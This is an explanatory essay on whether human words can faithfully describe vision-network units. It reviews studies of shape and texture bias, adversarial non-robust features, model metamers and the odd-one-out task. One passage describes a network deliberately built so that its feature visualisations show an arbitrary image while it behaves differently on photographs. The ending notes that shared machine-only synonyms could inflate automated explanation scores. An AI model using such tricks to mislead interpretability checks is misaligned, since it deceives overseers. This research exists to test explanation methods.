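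When people's answers matched either the shape or the texture, they matched the shape 96% of the time. The figure was 43% for AlexNet, 31% for GoogLeNet, 22% for ResNet-50 and 17% for VGG-16. People's attention to shape may explain why GoogLeNet's fur-texture unit looks at first like a dog-head detector.

Geirhos and colleagues suspected that networks favored texture over shape because of their training data. A network that could use only patches of 9 × 9 pixels had the right class among its top five guesses for 70% of ImageNet photographs, so local detail reveals much about the class. They repainted ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings so that texture no longer indicated the class. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images chose shape over texture 81% of the time.

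In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue that the mixed images were unfair. The texture covered the background as well as the object, and included colours and pieces of outline. People also answered by clicking icons with silhouettes, which may have drawn their attention to shape.

Burgert and colleagues instead removed one cue at a time from 800 ordinary photographs and compared 20 people with 12 networks. To disrupt overall shape, they cut each photograph into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the squares. A 6 × 6 grid also disrupted local shape, such as the outline of an ear. A smoothing filter reduced texture, and conversion to greyscale removed colour. The table shows what share of their original accuracy people and some of the networks kept.

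| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, older training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, newer training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

If the older ResNet-50 had relied mainly on texture, it should have performed well on the 6 × 6 grid, because texture survives inside each small square. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks depend on local shape instead. The comparison between columns is less certain, because by their own measure the filter removed only about half of the texture, and shuffling squares adds false edges.

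The mixed images were also flawed because people often disagreed about which texture an image contained. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that agreement, measured by Fleiss's kappa, was 0.29 for texture and 0.73 for shape. The networks' results also depended on which answers were allowed. When convolutional networks (the family that includes ResNet-50) could choose any ImageNet class, they named the shape in 4% of images and the texture in 21%. When limited to the test's own categories, they named the shape in 20% and the texture in 30%. Going by these averages, the proportion of shape answers among those naming either the shape or the texture rose from 16% to 40% with no change to the networks.

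The gap has narrowed, whatever the right measure is. In the table, CLIP is within three percentage points of people in every column. But a model's answers can be more human-like than its visual units. According to *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (2026), models that combine vision and language are more shape-biased than their vision encoders.

These differences mostly threaten the accuracy of explanations, because people have words for fur, mesh and ears but are likely to name the whole object instead. If the feature responds to fur, testing the label on other furry things can expose the mistake.

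### Cues that people can't see

Cues that people can't see are harder to put into words. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) studied such cues in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* using *adversarial examples*, which are images altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a network misclassify them.

Suppose a network has to tell dogs ($y = 1$) from cats ($y = -1$), and a feature $f$ assigns each image $x$ a number, with mean 0 and variance 1 over all images. The feature is *useful* if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

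$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] > 0$$

It is *robust* if it stays useful after the most harmful change $\delta$ from a set of permitted small changes:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_{\delta}\, y f(x + \delta)\big] > 0$$

A *non-robust feature* is useful but not robust. Suppose furriness and a faint pixel pattern both average 0.5 on dogs and −0.5 on cats, so they are equally useful. If a small change to the image can move furriness by only 0.1, its worst-case average for dogs is 0.4. If the same change can move the pattern by 2, its worst-case average for dogs is −1.5, which indicates a cat. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so it doesn't favor furriness over the pattern.

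To find out whether real photographs contain useful cues of this kind, Ilyas and colleagues did the following:

1. Take a photograph of, say, a dog, and pick another class as the target, such as "cat".
2. Change the pixels slightly until an ordinary network classifies the photograph as a cat. People still see a dog.
3. Label the photograph "cat", and treat the rest of the training set in the same way.
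4. Train a new network on these apparently mislabelled images, and test it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with random target classes | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with one fixed target for each class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

If every dog in the training set is labeled "cat", a network that learns what dogs look like to people will call ordinary dogs cats and be wrong nearly every time. The new network in the last row was right 43.7% of the time on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, so it must have learned from the invisible changes.

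Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as a network relies on such features, explanations of it cannot be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network. Their argument also applies to feature visualisations, because the fine-grained noise that researchers suppress in these images may be part of what the unit responds to.

The experiment shows that invisible cues can be enough for classification, but not that single units represent them separately. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some non-robust features are entangled with robust ones and may be easier to interpret than they seem. If a unit responds to fur and to a faint pattern that always accompanies fur, the label "fur" could have perfect precision and recall on ordinary photographs but still leave out part of what activates the unit.

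People also have some sense of what misleads a network. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people guessed which labels computers would give to adversarial images, and scored well above chance on most of them. Some adversarial examples exploit a fault in the network rather than a hidden concept that people have no name for. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these faults "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots of one particular network, and distinguishes the examples that exploit them from those that use non-robust features.

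Models may keep using non-robust features even as they improve in other ways. Ilyas and colleagues expect them to do so unless training explicitly discourages it. *Adversarial training* does this by including altered images with their correct labels. The more useful visualisations of the robust ResNet-50 suggest that it may also help with explanations.

### Images that a network treats as the same

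A network can also ignore differences that are obvious to people. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, generated images to show what networks ignore. They named these images *model metamers*, after physically different stimuli, such as certain mixtures of light, that look identical to people. They made and tested a metamer as follows:

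1. Record the activations of all units at one stage of a network for a natural photograph.
2. Start with random noise, and adjust the pixels until the activations at that stage nearly match.
3. Check that the network assigns the same class to both images.
4. Ask people which of 16 categories the new image belongs to.

If the network ignored only what people ignore, people would recognise the metamer as easily as the network does. People could often recognise metamers from early stages, but their accuracy fell from stage to stage in all ten standard vision models. It was close to chance at the latest stages, where many metamers looked like noise. Five of the ten models had been trained on larger datasets than the standard ImageNet. Results were similar for models trained without labels.

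Training on the repainted ImageNet images, which makes networks rely more on shape, did not make metamers easier for people to recognise. Adversarial training did, but metamers from late stages were still harder to recognise than photographs. Among 25 adversarially trained models, the more robust ones did not reliably have more recognisable metamers.

Part of the gap is specific to each network. When people had trouble recognising one model's metamers, other models tended to fail to recognise them too. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) reports that matching several models at once makes metamers more recognisable. But groups of adversarially robust vision transformers produced metamers that looked natural and still scored low on recognisability, so newer designs have not closed this gap.

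Every unit at the matched stage has nearly the same activation on an image and its metamer. If a photograph of a dog activates a unit labeled "dogs", its metamer will too, even if people see only noise in it. This lowers the label's recall, but only on a probing dataset that includes metamers, which collections of ordinary photographs don't. So metamers are good evidence that labels fail on unusual inputs, but weak evidence that they fail within a normal dataset.

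### Familiar labels for unfamiliar groups

Networks and people can also see ordinary photographs differently. In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) used a task in which people see three objects and pick the odd one out. Given a dog, a cat and a car, most would pick the car. The researchers had 4.7 million human choices covering 1,854 objects. They simulated the same task for VGG-16 by comparing its activations in the second-to-last layer. They treated the two images whose activations had the largest dot product as the pair, and the third as the odd one out.

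They then looked for a small set of dimensions that could predict the choices. Each dimension gives an image a score of zero or more, much as a unit does. People's choices yielded 68 dimensions and the network's yielded 70. Twelve people labelled the network's dimensions after looking at images that scored high on each one. Many labels were familiar, such as food, technology, round or green. Three further checks seemed to support the labels: heatmaps of the important image regions, images generated to maximise a dimension, and edits to colour, shape and background.

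But a direct comparison with the human dimensions showed differences. One of the network's dimensions appeared to represent animals, and its highest-scoring images overlapped with those of the human animal dimension. However, it had very low values for some animals and high values for cages and mesh. The low-scoring animals lower the precision of the label "animals", and the cages and mesh lower its recall. A dimension for string-like objects also included things that were not like string. The best-matched pairs of dimensions had correlations of up to 0.80.

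Raters also judged more of the network's dimensions to be visual, or a mix of visual and semantic, whereas most human dimensions were semantic. This visual bias was smaller in CLIP. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) found that a model's size and design had essentially no effect on how well it matched human similarity judgements, while its training data and objective mattered much more. Scale alone is therefore unlikely to close this gap.

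The explanation of the animal dimension is understandable but clearly inaccurate, though an accurate one may still exist. "Animals, or the kinds of surroundings in which people photograph them" might fit, or a visual pattern might link fur and mesh. To find out, somebody would have to test other descriptions on images from the dimension's whole range, not just compare the dimension with its nearest human counterpart.

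### Pictures in place of words

*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) showed that a feature visualisation, a computer-generated image meant to show what a unit responds to, can be unrelated to what the unit does with photographs. Replacing words with these images may therefore not give a reliable explanation, even though a computer makes them without using human categories.

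They started by manipulating InceptionV1. Suppose unit $F$ responds to feathers and unit $D$ to doughnuts. The researchers trained a classifier $E$ that outputs 1 for natural photographs and 0 for the synthetic images that appear during visualisation. With a large constant $k$, they could then build a deceptive unit $A$:

$$B = \text{ReLU}(D - kE) \qquad C = \text{ReLU}(F - k(1 - E)) \qquad A = B + C$$

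For a photograph, $E$ is 1, so $B$ is zero and $A$ equals $F$. During visualisation, $E$ is 0, so $C$ is zero and $A$ equals $D$. As a result, $A$ responds to feathers in photographs, but its visualisation shows a doughnut. Geirhos and colleagues could make the last layer's visualisations show any image they chose, including the Mona Lisa, while the network's ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

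A second method, which needed no classifier, relied on the fact that visualisations usually activate a unit far more than any photograph does. The researchers added units to ResNet-50 that stay inactive until activation exceeds the highest level seen on photographs, and then take over. All 512 visualisations in one layer then looked nearly identical, while the network's accuracy did not change.

Few networks contain deliberate tricks like these, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested an ordinary InceptionV1. They compared the activations in each layer for three kinds of pair: two photographs of the same class, two photographs of different classes, and a photograph with a visualisation of its class. They rescaled the similarities so that photographs of the same class scored 1 and photographs of different classes scored 0. Through the first two thirds of the network, visualisations scored close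 to 0. A visualisation of "cat" activated these layers no more like a photograph of a cat than like one of a pizza. The similarity rose only in the last third.

They conclude that feature visualisations do not explain how networks process natural images. The result covers only visualisations of units in the last layer. A score of 1 is also hard to reach, because photographs of a class share backgrounds and lighting that a visualisation may leave out. But the score is near 0 in the middle layers, which supposedly detect textures and parts of objects, and that is far lower than these omissions would suggest.

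Even perfect visualisations show only the images that activate a unit most and least. Two units can share both images and both activation values, yet one can be near its maximum on almost every other image while the other is near its minimum. Geirhos and colleagues proved that, for neural networks in general, no method of using the two images to predict a unit's activation on other images can guarantee a better prediction than the midpoint between its highest and lowest activation. This holds even if the unit is known to be a convex function.

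The proof is a worst-case result, and real units are not arbitrary functions. In the two-choice experiments, visualisations helped people somewhat. Still, the proof means that a visualisation can't be trusted without further evidence. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to form hypotheses rather than to confirm them, and always combining visualisations with natural images.

### Training networks on human judgements

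Instead of finding words for a network's concepts, researchers could change the network so that its concepts fit existing words. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, developed a method called AligNet:

1. Apply a linear transformation to the internal state of a large vision model, chosen so that its similarities match people's odd-one-out choices. This model becomes the teacher.
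2. Group the ImageNet photographs into clusters that the teacher treats as similar.
3. Form sets of three photographs, two from one cluster and one from another, and record how similar the teacher finds each pair.
4. Fine-tune other models to reproduce these similarities.

Fine-tuning had a large effect on the models' behaviour. In a new test based on 473 people's judgements, models had to find the odd one out among broadly different things. Their agreement with the majority's choice rose from 36–57% to 66–69%, while a single person agreed with the majority 62% of the time. One model placed lizards near plants and fruits with similar colours and textures before fine-tuning, and near other animals afterwards. In 32 of 40 comparisons, models also became better at learning a class from one example. They misclassified fewer of the natural photographs that usually confuse networks.

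These tests measure the behaviour of whole models and the similarities between their internal states. They don't show whether single units became easier to explain, and the method gives no strong reason to expect that they did. Suppose a layer has two units, and animals produce the state (1, 0) while vehicles produce (0, 1), so each unit has a simple label. Rotating the space by 45 degrees turns these states into (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). The rotation preserves all dot products, so both versions match human similarity judgements equally well, but the second unit now activates for both animals and vehicles.

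In practice, fine-tuning starts from an existing model and penalises large changes, so it probably won't rotate the units freely. But nothing in it rewards a unit for matching a human concept. In the two-choice experiments, models with more human-like decisions were also no easier to interpret. A direct test would explain the same units before and after fine-tuning and compare the correlation scores over a whole dataset. An autoencoder trained on the fine-tuned state might find more familiar features, and the same comparison could check this.

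### Teaching people new concepts

People can also learn at least some of the unfamiliar concepts that machines use. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) describes, as its main example, a study in which Schut and colleagues extracted new chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to four grandmasters, all of whom had won world titles.

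Teaching doesn't make an explanation more accurate, but it can help people understand an accurate one, which weakens the step from the argument's premises to its conclusion. But the chess example is a favourable case. The pupils were among the best players in the world, and Hewitt and colleagues stress that a new concept has to be within the learner's reach. A visual cue too faint to see may be beyond that reach unless it can be amplified. Each concept also takes time to teach, and a network may have thousands of units. If many of a network's distinctions are unique to it, as the metamers suggest, people would have to learn a new set for the next network.

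### Coining words for machine concepts

Hewitt and colleagues propose that people and machines should share new words. They argue that a familiar label encourages people to assume a unit's concept is the same as theirs. For example, OpenAI found a unit that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". A new word, such as "sentiment" with a subscript M for "machine", would remind readers that the two concepts may differ. The same subscript on "animal" would have been a useful warning about VGG-16's animal dimension.

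Hewitt and colleagues also respond to the objection that existing words are enough. They accept that ordinary language could probably describe any concept, but the description might be long. People could talk about houses without the word "house", but they would have to repeat the definition each time, and could not easily form words like "houseboat" or "courthouse". Hewitt and colleagues also argue that models with superhuman abilities are likely to widen the gap, in reply to the objection that it will close by itself as models improve.

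To show how a new word could work, researchers added one to the vocabulary of Gemma, a Google language model. They kept the model fixed and trained only the list of numbers that represents the word, using pairs of better and worse responses. One word trained this way stood for variety. When guessing a number from 1 to 9, Gemma nearly always chose 5 or 7, and even 100 guesses gave it only about a 20% chance of finding the right one. With the new word in the prompt, its guesses varied much more.

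Hewitt and colleagues trained another word to convey a concept in the opposite direction, from the model to people. They used responses that Gemma had rated high or low, so the word stood for "good" by Gemma's ratings. Asking for an extremely "good" tiramisu recipe in this sense produced effusive language, and asking for an extremely "not good" one produced a refusal. On average, Gemma rated the "good" kind of response 3.8 out of 5 and the "not good" kind 3.2, so the word only partly captured what Gemma rates highly.

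These words stand for patterns in a model's responses, not for units. Hewitt and colleagues say that new words don't resolve whether an explanation is faithful to the model, and they judge a word by whether it communicates something useful. People also can't use a new name for a unit to predict anything until they learn what it means, which they would have to do from examples covering the unit's whole range of activations.

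However, new words can reveal that a model uses an old word in an unexpected way. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) describes a new word that made a version of Gemma answer in a single sentence. When the researchers asked the model for synonyms, its list included "lack", which few people would connect with short answers. They call words that have such a meaning for the model but not for people *machine-only synonyms*. If the explainer and the scorer are versions of the same language model, they might share these meanings, and an explanation that relies on them would get a high automated score but mislead human readers.
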